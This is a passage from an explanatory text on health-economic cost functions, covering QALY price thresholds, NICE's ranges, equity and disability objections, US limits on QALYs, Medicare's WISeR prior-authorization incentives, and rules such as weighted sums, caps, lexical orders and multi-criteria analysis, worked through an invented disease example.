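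The usual reply is that every choice implies some weighting. A doctor who accepts a patient's refusal of treatment has put autonomy above the lost benefit, even without using a formula. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) say in *How to Use AI Ethically for Ethical Decision-Making* that METHAD, when it only assists a human decision, has the advantage of making explicit which principles are involved and how much weight each one gets. Others can then challenge a weight they think is wrong.

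The reply is correct that a single choice implies a weighting, but one choice reveals very little about it. MedEthEx's case 2 shows only that a point of autonomy is worth more than one point of benefit, and case 4 shows that it is worth less than two. These limits apply to refusals that are not fully autonomous. In case 1, where the refusal is fully autonomous, a point of autonomy has to be worth more than 2.7 points of benefit, assuming that harm counts at least as much as benefit. The objection is therefore also correct that the weighting changes with the circumstances.

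A cost function can allow for this if people can say which circumstances matter. In MedEthEx, what matters is whether the refusal is fully autonomous, and scoring that differently is enough to make fixed weights work. Cases are harder when experienced clinicians agree on what to do but can't say which circumstance made the difference. METHAD's results suggest that such cases are common in some areas of medicine and rare in others, since the same network matched ethicists on 92% of refusals but only 60% of cases about futile treatment. Small samples and gaps in the 20 questions could also explain the difference. Chandak and colleagues did not measure whether weights change with the clinical context. They could estimate weights from the psychiatric cases, for example, and check how well those weights predict choices about newborns, but this would take many more cases.

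Another part of the objection, which has no easy answer, is that good clinicians often resolve a conflict between principles by finding an option nobody had proposed, such as a short trial of treatment or another conversation with the family. VALUEPRISM excludes such options so that it can compare answers. Its weights therefore describe what people do once compromise has failed and can't measure how good someone is at avoiding the conflict.

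Informed refusals also show where weights stop being useful. Suppose a patient with a 20% risk of the invented disease understands the situation and refuses treatment. With a harm weight of 2, treatment would have an expected benefit of 0.30 QALY and a weighted harm of 0.16 QALY. A committee that accepts the refusal therefore values respect for it at more than 0.14 QALY. If it would also accept the refusal at a 90% risk, that value must be more than 1.33 QALY. Meier and colleagues report that most ethicists would respect such a refusal even if the patient were certain to die, so no realistic number of QALYs is high enough. It is simpler to remove treatment from the options when a competent patient refuses it, and to use the cost function to choose among the rest.

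## Putting money and health on one scale

The cost functions so far compare health only with health. A treatment that would help a patient can still use up money that would have helped somebody else more. To count that money, an analyst needs a price per QALY, written λ. If treatment adds ΔE QALYs to a patient's expected health and costs ΔC more than not treating, it is worth its cost when

λΔE − ΔC > 0.

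The left-hand side is the net monetary benefit. Many studies instead report the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, ΔC/ΔE, and compare it with λ. The two rules agree when a treatment improves health and costs more, but negative ratios are ambiguous. A treatment that saves £1,000 and adds 0.1 QALY has a ratio of −£10,000 per QALY, and so does one that costs £1,000 and loses 0.1 QALY. At £25,000 per QALY, the net monetary benefit is £3,500 for the first and −£3,500 for the second.

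### A price for the invented treatment

Suppose that treating the invented disease costs £6,000 per patient, sick or well. A patient with risk p expects to gain pB − (1 − p)H from treatment, so the net monetary benefit is zero when

λ[pB − (1 − p)H] = C,

where C is the £6,000. Dividing by λ and collecting the terms in p gives

p* = (H + C/λ) / (B + H).

The new term, C/λ, is the price of treatment converted to QALYs. It works like an extra side effect that every treated patient suffers. With B = 1.5 and H = 0.1, the thresholds are:

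| Price per QALY | £6,000 in QALYs | Treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.30 | 25.0% |
| £25,000 | 0.24 | 21.3% |
| £30,000 | 0.20 | 18.8% |
| £35,000 | 0.17 | 17.0% |

The threshold was 6.25% when money was left out. A patient with a 20% risk gains 0.22 QALY from treatment, at a cost of about £27,300 per QALY, so the clinician should treat if λ is £30,000 per QALY but not if it is £25,000. The threshold depends on the price of treatment as much as on λ. If the drug lost its patent and the price halved to £3,000, the threshold with λ at £25,000 would fall to 13.8%, which is a larger drop than if the price stayed the same and λ rose to £35,000.

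Treatment can be good value on average but poor value for some patients. Suppose λ is £25,000 per QALY, and half of a group have a 10% risk while the other half have a 40% risk. Treating everyone adds an average of 0.30 QALY per patient, at £20,000 per QALY. The high-risk half gain 0.54 QALY each, at about £11,100 per QALY, but the low-risk half gain only 0.06, at £100,000 per QALY. Treating everyone therefore has a net monetary benefit of £1,500 per member of the whole group, and treating only the high-risk half raises this to £3,750.

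### Two meanings of λ

The price per QALY can mean what people would pay for health. Researchers estimate this by asking people what they would pay to avoid an illness, or by looking at choices such as taking a dangerous job for higher wages. If someone would pay £500 to avoid a month at a utility of 0.7, which is a loss of 0.025 QALY, the implied price is £20,000 per QALY. *The Willingness to Pay for a Quality Adjusted Life Year* (Ryen and Svensson, 2015) reviewed 24 such studies and found a trimmed mean of about €74,000 and a median of about €24,000, in 2010 prices. The estimates vary partly because the amount people offer does not rise in proportion to the health they would get. If the same person would pay £1,000 to save 0.1 QALY, the implied price falls to £10,000 per QALY.

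The other meaning is opportunity cost, the health that other patients lose when a fixed budget pays for the treatment. Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the Estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence Cost-Effectiveness Threshold*, compared English local health authorities that spent different amounts on the same kinds of disease. They estimated how many deaths extra spending prevented and extended the result to quality of life. Their central estimate, based on 2008 spending, was £12,936 per QALY. Extending the result to quality of life required strong assumptions, because the data covered deaths much better than pain or disability.

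American health care has no single fixed budget, so *A Health Opportunity Cost Threshold for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in the United States* (Vanness, Lomas and Ahn, 2021) estimates the health lost when higher spending raises insurance premiums. In its simulation, an extra $10 million of spending raises premiums enough for 1,860 people to give up their insurance. Five of them die as a result, and the total loss from death and illness is 96 QALYs, or one QALY for every $104,000.

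Which meaning to use depends on whether the budget can grow. A hospital with a fixed budget should use the opportunity cost, because the amount the public would pay for a QALY doesn't give the hospital any more to spend. At an opportunity cost of £12,936 per QALY, the threshold for the invented disease is 35.2%. A government deciding how much to spend on health has reason to ask what people would pay. If that amount is well above the opportunity cost, the budget is probably too small. But a clinician who acts on the higher figure before the budget grows takes more health from other patients than the treatment provides.

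### The official English range

NICE now uses a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY when it appraises new medicines, according to its website. The previous range was £20,000 to £30,000. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), a medicine's cost per QALY was expected to be below £20,000 under the old range. Between £20,000 and £30,000, committees also considered factors such as uncertainty and how innovative the drug was, and above £30,000 they did not consider it cost-effective.

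The higher range applies only to technology appraisals, the reviews that decide whether the health service will fund a new product. NICE is waiting for the government to decide whether to extend it to clinical guidelines and other guidance. If each committee used the lower end of its range as the cutoff, a guideline committee would recommend the invented treatment from a 25% risk and an appraisal committee from 21.3%, even with the same patients, drug and price. NICE also will not routinely reopen past rejections, so a drug it turned down at £27,000 per QALY stays rejected unless the company has good reason to request a new appraisal.

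The government decided to raise the range, and The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reported the decision as part of that deal. *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer*, a critical post on the blog occamresearch, argues that trade talks prompted the rise, not a review of opportunity cost. NICE's announcement partly supports this, since it describes the aim as helping the life sciences sector and the wider economy. That aim is legitimate for a government, but it provides no estimate of what people would pay for health or what other patients lose.

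NICE expects the change to add three to five medicines a year to the 70 or so that it already recommends. If the estimate by Claxton and colleagues is right, each £25,000 that the health service diverts to a new drug gains one QALY, while other patients lose 1.9. Inflation since 2008 will have narrowed that gap. The patients who lose are hard to identify, because their scan came later or their ward had fewer staff, whereas those who need the new drug have a diagnosis and often a charity to speak for them.

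### Paying more for some patients' health

A single price per QALY values health equally whoever gets it, which conflicts with many accounts of justice. The usual adjustment is an equity weight, a number that multiplies the QALYs of patients with a stronger claim. NICE's severity modifier multiplies them by 1.2 if patients lose at least 12 QALYs or 85% of their expected future health to the disease, and by 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs or 95%. Patients with the invented disease lose only 2.0 QALYs, so they would be unlikely to qualify. If they did, a weight of 1.2 would lower the threshold to 18.8%, the same effect as raising λ from £25,000 to £30,000. A weight of 1.7 would lower it to 15.1%.

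Unlike the harm weight, an equity weight multiplies both benefit and harm, so it cannot change a threshold based on health alone. It lowers this threshold only because it gives the patient's health more weight relative to the £6,000.

The number of patients who qualify also depends on how analysts measure health. When NICE planned its switch to the new British value set, it included the effect on the severity modifier in its impact assessment. The new set gives most health states a higher utility, so the same illness will often appear to take away less health. Some diseases could therefore lose their extra weight even though the patients are no better off.

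NICE accepts a higher price for some groups. It says it took health inequalities into account for a gene therapy for sickle cell disease, and it uses £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for ultra-rare diseases. In the running example, those two figures would give thresholds of 10% and 7.5%. NICE's reason is that medicines for very few patients are difficult to develop and test. This explains why a company needs a higher price, but it does not show that someone with a rare disease has a stronger claim than someone equally ill with a common one. A supporter could answer that, without the higher price, people with rare diseases would have no treatments, through no fault of their own.

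The main difficulty with these weights is that they are usually applied only to the patients who gain. If a health service gives a QALY a weight of 1.7, it accepts the loss of up to 1.7 ordinary QALYs elsewhere to gain it, and some of the people who lose them may be just as ill. A consistent calculation would give those people's losses the same weight, but nobody knows exactly who they are.

### The disability objection

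The National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, objects that QALYs place a lower value on treatments that extend the lives of people with chronic illnesses and disabilities. Suppose a QALY is valued at £25,000 and a drug that costs £200,000 extends life by ten years. The drug's benefit is worth £250,000 for someone who would live those years in full health (10 QALYs), but £150,000 for someone with a disability and a utility of 0.6 (6 QALYs). By this measure, the drug is worth its price only for the first person, even though both would gain ten years of life.

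The objection can also apply when treatment does not extend life. In the running example, suppose that a disabled patient has a utility of 0.6 before the invented disease, and that the disease and the side effects each reduce quality of life by the same percentage as in anyone else. The patient's losses are then 0.6 times as large, so B is 0.9 and H is 0.06. The threshold based on health alone is still 6.25%, but including the £6,000 at £25,000 per QALY raises it to 0.30/0.96, or 31.3%, compared with 21.3% for other patients. If the disease and the side effects both take the same number of QALYs from everyone instead, the threshold stays at 21.3%. Whether a disabled patient gets treatment can therefore depend on an assumption about how two illnesses combine, even though that assumption does not affect the medical threshold.

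Defenders of the QALY have two good replies. First, agencies such as NICE judge a drug by its average effect on the people who would take it, and do not calculate a separate value for each disabled patient. This protects a wheelchair user who needs a common heart drug, but not someone whose disease both disables and shortens life, because everyone who takes a drug for that disease has reduced utility. Second, relieving disability counts as a gain in QALYs. Raising a patient's utility from 0.6 to 0.9 counts three times as much as raising another's from 0.9 to 1.0. This does not help people whose disability is untreatable and who want to live longer.

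Others have tried to change the measure. The National Council on Disability describes alternatives including the equal value of life years gained, which gives every added year the same value whatever the patient's health. Both people in the £200,000 example then gain the same amount. But a drug that adds five years in a hospital bed also scores the same for those years as one that adds five years at home. Health years in total, another alternative, avoids this by counting added years and improvements in quality separately, then adding them instead of multiplying. Both measures raise the value of extending life relative to improving it, so with a fixed budget, some of the money for life-extending treatments would come from treatments for pain or depression.

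### Limits in American law

Section 1182 of the US Social Security Act (Social Security Administration, *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research*) restricts the use of QALYs in two main ways. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds comparisons of treatments, may not use a dollars-per-QALY threshold to establish what care is cost-effective or recommended. The health secretary may not use a QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for coverage, payment or incentives in Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people.

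The section also bars the secretary from using the institute's research to stop or discourage patients from choosing a treatment based on how they weigh a longer life against the risk of disability. But Medicare may still use research that compares how well treatments extend life, even where the difference is due to a patient's age or disability.

A May 2024 rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024), bars organisations that receive federal health funding from denying people a service, or giving them unequal access to it, on the basis of any measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. The rule is aimed at the £200,000 example and allows measures that value improvements in quality of life. The House of Representatives passed a broader bill in February 2024, covering federal agencies and private plans within Medicare and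 Medicaid. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *House Passes QALY Ban Bill* (2024), experts worried that the bill's phrase "similar measures" could stifle all research comparing treatments.

Medicare therefore has no official λ, although it must decide what to pay for. Researchers can still calculate a threshold, as Mittman and colleagues did for blood clots at $100,000 per QALY.

### Whose money counts

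The £6,000 was a cost to the health service, but a treatment may also cost other people money. *How Should Economic Value Be Considered in Treatment Decisions for Individual Patients?* (Smith, 2021) describes two perspectives that guidelines recommend for economic studies. The health care perspective includes what insurers and patients pay for medical care. The societal perspective includes all costs, such as patients' time and lost earnings. Using a hospital's accounts can lead to a different result from either perspective. The table shows invented cases, all at £25,000 per QALY.

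| Whose money counts | Cost of treating one patient | Treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | – | 6.25% |
| Health service | £6,000 | 21.3% |
| Society, if treatment saves a sick patient £10,000 in earnings | £6,000, minus £10,000 if the patient is sick | 17.0% |
| Patient who pays £1,000 of the bill | £1,000 | 8.8% |
| Hospital that receives a £6,500 fee | £500 profit | 5.0% |

The hospital's threshold is lower than the one based on health alone. A hospital that followed it would treat patients with a 5.5% risk, who on average lose more health from treatment than they gain. The societal threshold raises a problem of justice, because retired patients have no earnings to protect. If earnings counted, workers would be treated once their risk reached 17.0%, but pensioners only at 21.3%. This is one reason a public health service might leave earnings out.

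Doctors have a duty to individual patients that a health service does not have in the same form. Smith argues that a doctor's duty to promote a patient's well-being includes not causing financial harm. Doctors also have a duty not to waste shared resources, so they should choose the cheaper of two similar treatments. When these duties conflict, the patient comes first. Smith adds that cost-effectiveness ratios describe average patients and are not meant to guide the choice for one person.

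This leaves a conflict in the running example. A patient with a 10% risk would gain 0.06 QALY from treatment, so the doctor has a reason to prescribe it, while the health service has a reason not to pay. The health service could address this by setting the 21.3% threshold openly in its guidelines, so doctors would not have to ration care at the bedside according to their own views about λ. They could then tell the patient honestly that the treatment would probably help a little, but that the health service does not fund it at this level of risk.

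### The patient's bill as a side effect

*Fidaxomicin versus Vancomycin for Clostridium difficile Infection* (Louie, Miller and colleagues, 2011) compared two antibiotics for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that causes severe diarrhoea. The drugs cured similar shares of patients, 88% with fidaxomicin and 86% with vancomycin. The infection came back in 15% of those who took fidaxomicin and 25% of those who took vancomycin. On health alone, fidaxomicin is the better choice for most patients, but it is much more expensive, and the bill can also harm a patient.

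Suppose one American patient has good insurance and would pay $50 more for fidaxomicin than for vancomycin, while another would pay $1,500 more. Ten patients have to take fidaxomicin instead of vancomycin to prevent one recurrence, so the extra cost per recurrence avoided is $500 at the first patient's price and $15,000 at the second's. The second patient might reasonably prefer vancomycin, particularly if they need the money for rent. A doctor who considers only the medical results would recommend the same drug to both.

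The bill can also undo the medical benefit. If the second patient cannot pay and goes home without any drug, the infection remains untreated. Suppose that this is as bad as five recurrences. Fidaxomicin prevents ten recurrences per 100 patients, so it would lose its advantage if just two of the 100 went untreated because of the price. Smith notes that doctors usually do not know what a patient will pay, since it depends on the insurer, the plan and the pharmacy. Smith also notes that patients want to discuss costs but rely on the doctor to bring them up.

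An insurer would do a different calculation. If fidaxomicin costs the insurer $4,000 more per patient and ten patients must be treated to prevent one recurrence, preventing that recurrence costs $40,000. The drug saves the insurer money only if treating a recurrence costs more than $40,000. Otherwise the insurer has to decide how much sparing a patient another infection is worth. A hospital that pays for the drug but not for later care has even less reason to supply it, because somebody else gets the savings.

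A cost function that includes the bill must convert it to QALYs at the patient's own rate. In the running example, the patient who pays £1,000 has a threshold of 8.8% if that money is worth 0.04 QALY to them. For a poorer patient, paying £1,000 might be as bad as losing 0.2 QALY, which would raise the threshold to 18.8%. Using the higher threshold respects the patient's circumstances, but it means poor people get less treatment for the same disease. A doctor can seldom do more about this than look for a cheaper drug or help with the bill, but an insurer or government could remove the difference by lowering the charge.

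### Payment terms as a cost function

Money can influence treatment even where nobody states a price per QALY. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year Medicare trial called WISeR in six states. Private companies, mostly technology firms, review advance requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. CMS encourages the companies to use artificial intelligence, but a human clinician must review every refusal. If a provider skips the advance request, the company reviews the claim after treatment and before Medicare pays.

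CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* confirms that CMS pays the companies from savings. For each refused request, CMS starts with the average Medicare spending on the service in the area, subtracts a percentage for claims that Medicare would have denied anyway, and takes 25% of the rest. It then multiplies the result by 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on a quality score, to get the payment. It pays nothing for an approval. If the average spending is $10,000 and Medicare already denied 10% of claims, the company earns up to $2,250 for a refusal, or $2,025 with the worst quality score.

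A company loses the payment if the provider resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval, or if a later appeal succeeds. Let R be the payment, q the chance that the refusal does not stand, and k the extra cost of refusing, including the clinician's review and any resubmissions. Refusing then earns more than approving when

(1 − q)R > k.

With R = $2,250 and k = $300, this is true for any q below about 87%. A patient who gives up after one refusal costs the company nothing. The formula does not include the patient's health, which affects the company's earnings only if someone challenges the refusal or CMS detects a mistake.

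CMS disagrees that this rewards wrongful refusals. In its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, it points out that the companies must apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, that they bear the cost of unlimited resubmissions, and that they get only one payment per patient for each service. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or end a contract. The threat of losing the contract could matter far more than the quality score, which reduces payments by at most 10%. How much it matters depends on how often CMS would detect and act on wrongful refusals.

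Early evidence shows that WISeR changed care, but not whether the change was good. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* describes a comparison of the six states with the rest of the country. Over the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15% and other targeted services by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline significantly, which suggests that the reviews caused the drop. The fall in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, perhaps because doctors learned what the reviewers required. The study could not determine whether the patients who went without care had needed it.

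Delay is another burden that the companies largely pass on to patients. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, writes that about 1,000 pages of government records show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. Cohen works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group that sued to get the records. Hanson's later Newsweek report, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, cites letters from CMS about a company with 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. Sixteen hospitals in Washington State reported waits of four to eight weeks for approval of procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care, and some companies blamed a rushed start.

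A different contract could remove the reward for refusing. According to Hanson, Medicare pays its regular claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they have no direct financial reason to prefer one answer. They also have less reason to look hard for the waste CMS wanted to reduce. CMS could instead pay for accuracy, with independent clinicians checking a random sample of approvals and refusals. It would then have to state how large the penalty for refusing necessary care should be compared with the penalty for approving useless care. The current contract leaves that cost ratio to the companies.

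## Rules for combining ethical and monetary costs

A price per QALY is only one way to bring money into a treatment decision. A hospital could also limit what it spends on each patient, consider money only when two treatments are equally good, or lay out the options and let someone choose. These rules can lead to different treatments even when everyone agrees on each treatment's cost and effects.

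Suppose a patient has three options. Option A is no treatment, which costs nothing and gains no QALYs. Option B costs £6,000 and gains 0.4 QALYs. Option C costs £10,000 and gains 1.0 QALYs.

### A weighted sum

A weighted sum multiplies each kind of gain or cost by a fixed number and adds the results. For health and money, it selects the option x with the highest value of

λE(x) − C(x),

where E(x) is the QALYs gained and C(x) is the cost. This is the net monetary benefit, and it assumes that one exchange rate applies to every pound and every QALY.

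B beats A only if 0.4λ is more than £6,000, so λ has to be above £15,000 per QALY. B beats C only if the £4,000 it saves is worth more than the 0.6 QALY it gives up, so λ has to be below £6,667 per QALY. No value of λ meets both conditions, so the rule never selects B. It selects A when λ is below £10,000 per QALY and C when λ is above that.

*ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on software for choosing between competing goals, calls an option like B unsupported, because no set of weights can select it. According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a weighted sum with positive weights always selects an efficient option, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every measure and better on one. The paper adds that weights can select every efficient option if the possible results form a convex set, which contains the whole straight line between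 any two of its points. Otherwise they may miss some. Here they miss B, because the straight line from A to C reaches 0.6 QALY at £6,000, while B gains only 0.4.

That line also suggests why ignoring B might be right. With £6 million for 1,000 such patients, a hospital could give everyone B and gain 400 QALYs, or give C to 600 patients and nothing to the other 400 and gain 600 QALYs. B is the worse choice if only the total matters, but someone who thinks justice requires treating similar patients alike might still prefer it.

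### A hard constraint

A constraint sets a limit on one cost and then does as well as possible on everything else:

choose the highest E(x) for which C(x) ≤ K.

With a cap K of £6,000 per patient, C is too expensive and B is better than A, so the rule selects B. The cap gives money no weight up to £6,000 and infinite weight above it. It therefore excludes C, although the extra 0.6 QALY would cost only £6,667 per QALY. If another treatment gained 0.399 QALY for £100, the rule would still select B, which would cost £5,900 more and gain only 0.001 QALY more.

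Under a cap on total spending, a hospital that treats the invented disease at £6,000 per patient gains the most health by treating the patients with the highest risks first. If the money runs out after it has treated everyone with a risk of at least 21.3%, its decisions are the same as under a price of £25,000 per QALY, much as a cap on harm can correspond to a harm weight. A cap on spending per patient has no such equivalent. A cap of £6,000 leaves the treatment threshold at a risk of 6.25%, but a cap of £5,900 rules out treatment even for a patient with a 90% risk, who would gain 1.34 QALYs.

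Constraints are useful when people can't agree on an exchange rate between different kinds of cost. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026), a study of AI that chooses diagnostic tests, lists an abdominal CT scan at $800, 20 minutes and 8 millisieverts of radiation, and a biopsy at $1,500, an hour and no radiation, but with the highest score for invasiveness. It notes that a hospital could weight these costs or limit them, with local clinical input needed either way. Clinicians who agree on a maximum radiation dose can set a limit without agreeing on what a millisievert is worth in dollars, which a weighted sum would require.

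A constraint can also forbid an action, such as treating a competent patient who has refused. The clinician can apply this constraint because they know whether the patient refused. A ban on causing death is harder to apply, since almost any drug might kill somebody. A committee would have to decide how small a risk is acceptable. Requiring a minimum sensitivity for a test also means choosing a number.

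### A lexical order

In a lexical order, the most important goal comes first, and the next one matters only when options tie. If health comes before money, the rule has two steps:

1. Find the largest health gain available, E*.
2. Among the options with E(x) = E*, choose the one with the lowest C(x).

This rule assumes that no amount of money is worth any loss of health. Among A, B and C, it selects C. If a fourth treatment cost £1 million and gained 1.001 QALYs, the rule would select it over C, spending another £990,000 to gain 0.001 QALY, or about nine hours in full health. For the invented disease, doctors following the rule would treat a patient with a 7% risk, who gains 0.012 QALY for £6,000, or £500,000 per QALY.

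Real treatments can have even worse ratios. *Cost-equivalence and Pluralism in Publicly-funded Health-care Systems* (Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2017) cites a study of erythropoietin, a drug that stimulates red blood cell production, in mildly anaemic patients awaiting orthopaedic surgery. The drug cost an extra £1,235 per patient and gained 0.00006 QALY, roughly half an hour in full health, so each QALY cost more than £20 million.

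With a short list of options, a high enough λ gives the same result as a lexical order. Any price above £10,000 per QALY selects C from the original three, and any price above £990 million selects the £1 million treatment. When options can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no price is high enough. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), a paper on planning robot movements, shows that in that case no method of combining the goals into one number can reproduce a lexical order.

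Exact ties are rare, so a practical version of the rule has to ignore small differences in health. Suppose differences below 0.05 QALY count as ties, and three treatments gain 1.00, 0.96 and 0.92 QALY, each cheaper than the one before. A doctor who compares them in pairs could move from the first to the second and then to the third, losing 0.08 QALY in total. Comparing every treatment with the most effective one prevents this, but the doctor would still give up 0.04 QALY to save £1.

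### A Pareto frontier

The last approach removes only the options that are clearly worse than another, which leaves the Pareto frontier. An option is removed if another gains at least as much health for no more money, and either gains more health or costs less. A, B and C all remain. A treatment that costs £8,000 and gains 0.3 QALY is removed, because B gains more health for less money. For the invented disease, the frontier is every threshold from 6.25% upwards, because lowering the threshold below that costs more and loses health.

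The table compares the four rules.

| Rule | Choice among A, B and C | Treatment threshold for the invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, £25,000 per QALY | C | 21.3% |
| Cap of £6,000 per patient | B | 6.25% |
| Health first, money breaks ties | C | 6.25% |
| Pareto frontier | Somebody chooses | Somebody chooses, from 6.25% upwards |

A frontier can be drawn without an exchange rate between the goals, but choosing an option from it reveals something about the chooser's own rate. With several goals, it also leaves too many options. The abstract test problems in *ParetoChat* averaged 162 efficient solutions with two goals and 4,928 with three. The software lets people search by describing what they want in ordinary language. In tests on the three-goal problems, with a simulated user whose preferences were a weighted sum hidden from the software, it found the best solution in only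 1 of 30 runs, although its choices ranked above about 90% of the frontier on average. Asking for at least 15 rounds of searching raised the number of successful runs to 9.

It can also be unclear from a person's wording which rule they want. In a trial on assigning orders to couriers, a user repeatedly asked for the smallest possible delivery delay, but the software kept using a weighted sum until the user explicitly requested a lexical order. A patient who says "I mainly want to avoid surgery" could mean that avoiding it should have a large weight, be an absolute limit or be the first priority, so a clinician would have to ask which one the patient means.

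### Multi-criteria decision analysis

Health agencies often want to consider more than QALYs and money, such as the severity of a disease or the lack of other treatments. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for this. *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* describes the usual steps: choose the criteria, measure how each option performs, convert the measurements to scores, weight the criteria and add everything up. It then remains to test how uncertain the result is. The most common form in health is a weighted sum,

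V(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + …,

where each s is a score, often from 0 to 100, and the weights add up to 1.

An analyst can get the weights by asking people to compare criteria in pairs. If a committee considers health twice as important as safety, and safety twice as important as cost, the weights are in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. If the committee also says that health is three times as important as cost, its answers conflict, because the first two imply that health is four times as important. The analyst then has to find the weights that best fit the answers or ask the committee again.

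*A model for priority setting of health technology assessment* used paired comparisons to decide which technologies an agency should evaluate first. The researchers presented 13 criteria to experts and kept the nine that scored above 75% for importance, including effectiveness, safety, budget impact, the number of vulnerable patients and cost-effectiveness in other countries. Comparing nine criteria in pairs takes 36 questions. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently answers to different questions vary together, was 0.697. The researchers considered this acceptable, though alpha does not test whether the weights are right. Individual experts also suggested adding ethical issues and the burden of disease, but the researchers left these out because the group reached no consensus on them.

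Weights mean little unless people know the range of each scale. Suppose an analyst scores options A, B and C from 0 to 100 on both health and cost, where no cost scores 100 and £10,000 scores 0. If health has a weight of 0.3 and cost a weight of 0.7, A scores 70, B scores 40 and C scores 30. Now add an option that nobody would choose, because it gains the same 1.0 QALY as C but costs £100,000. The cost scale has to extend to £100,000, so C's cost score rises from 0 to 90 and its total rises to 93. A still scores 70, so the decision changes from A to C.

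The weights did not change, but the price per QALY they imply rose from about £4,300 to £43,000. B still can't win under any weights on the original scales, because it always scores 40 and either A or C scores at least 50. *Reconciling ACEA and MCDA* proposes tying the scores to QALYs, so that a severity criterion, for example, adds a stated amount of healthy life. An agency could then use the same scale for every drug. People would also have to state how much health the other criteria are worth, which they can avoid when they only give severity a weight of 20%.

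### Counting the same thing twice

Adding scores for overlapping criteria can give one effect more influence than intended. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* found this in models for rare-disease drugs. One model, by Iskrov and colleagues, has separate criteria for clinical effectiveness, health benefits and cost-effectiveness, so a more effective drug can score higher on all three. *Balanced assessment systems revisited* notes that an agency probably counts efficacy and safety twice if it scores them directly and then gives points for favourable assessments abroad.

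Side effects can also be counted twice. In the running example, the 0.1 QALY that a well patient loses from treatment already includes them. If a committee adds a separate penalty of 0.1 for side effects, H becomes 0.2 and the threshold rises from 6.25% to 11.8%. The committee has then given harm a weight of 2 without discussing it. If it had already chosen a harm weight of 3, the penalty would raise the weight to 4 and the threshold from 16.7% to 21.1%.

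A committee may have good reason to give harm more weight, but it should choose that weight deliberately instead of counting the same harm under overlapping criteria. The hospital bill for a side effect is a separate loss from the patient's pain, so both belong in the calculation. It is less clear whether to add lost earnings, because people may have already considered their income when they rated how bad a state of health would be.

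Removing every overlap between criteria can leave out something people care about. *Adaptation and Evaluation of a Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Model for Lyme Disease* used separate criteria for the risk from ticks, the number of cases and how many of those cases spread through the body. Its researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the importance of effectiveness. They suggest weighting the general category first. If effectiveness gets 40% of the total weight, dividing that share among three criteria or ten does not increase its influence.

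### Whether doctors may weigh cost at the bedside

A health service with a good rule still has to decide who should apply it. *Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands* defines bedside rationing as a physician withholding a beneficial service because of what it costs someone other than the patient. For example, a physician would be rationing if they refused a patient with a 10% risk the £6,000 treatment to save the health service money, but not if they chose a cheaper drug because the patient couldn't afford the better one.

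Professional codes disagree about how far doctors should go in considering cost, and their positions resemble the rules above. An earlier American Medical Association opinion, reprinted in AMA (2011), described a duty to do everything possible for the individual patient. In 2012 the AMA adopted a policy that doctors should recommend the cheaper option when the likely benefit is similar. O'Reilly (2012) reported objections that this could limit doctors' ability to speak up for their patients. Under the current version, the AMA's *Physician Stewardship of Health Care Resources* (2022), doctors should still put the individual patient first, and should save resources when the balance of benefit and harm is similar. This is a lexical order that ignores small differences, though the code does not define how small they must be.

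*Leadership and management*, guidance from Britain's General Medical Council, comes closer to treating resource limits as a constraint set by others. It tells doctors to make patients their first concern, follow agreed criteria for access to treatment and be open about limits on resources. It warns that doctors who decide case by case, without an agreed policy, risk unfair discrimination. The Physician Charter goes further towards weighing cost. The version published by the ABIM Foundation, an American medical charity, requires doctors to base care on "the wise and cost-effective management of limited clinical resources". *Who decides who goes first* calls a doctor in this role a "double agent", who has to serve both the patient and everyone else who needs care.

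Opponents of bedside rationing argue that patients will lose trust in a doctor who is also trying to limit spending, and that doctors will make different decisions about the same patient. In the running example, a patient with a 20% risk would get treatment from a doctor who values a QALY at £35,000 but not from one who values it at £20,000. A shared threshold removes that difference, and patients can challenge it openly.

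Supporters reply that doctors cannot avoid judgements about cost. The AMA's ethics council, quoted in *Self-Reported Rationing Behavior Among US Physicians*, pointed out that doctors already decide whether small benefits are worthwhile, such as when choosing how often to repeat a laboratory test. No guideline could cover every such choice. *Context and scale* suggests dropping the word "rationing" and asking separately whether a decision concerns one patient or a whole population, and whether it is ordinary allocation or an extraordinary reallocation. Declining to repeat a blood test and taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another both happen at the bedside, but they need different justifications.

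The case for outside limits is strongest for expensive treatments that many doctors prescribe, for which an agency can set a threshold in advance. For small everyday choices, a doctor's own judgement is hard to replace. The World Medical Association's *International Code of Medical Ethics* (2022) can accommodate both. It calls for prudent use of shared resources but forbids doctors to change a sound medical judgement because of non-medical instructions.

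### Letting patients choose a cheaper treatment

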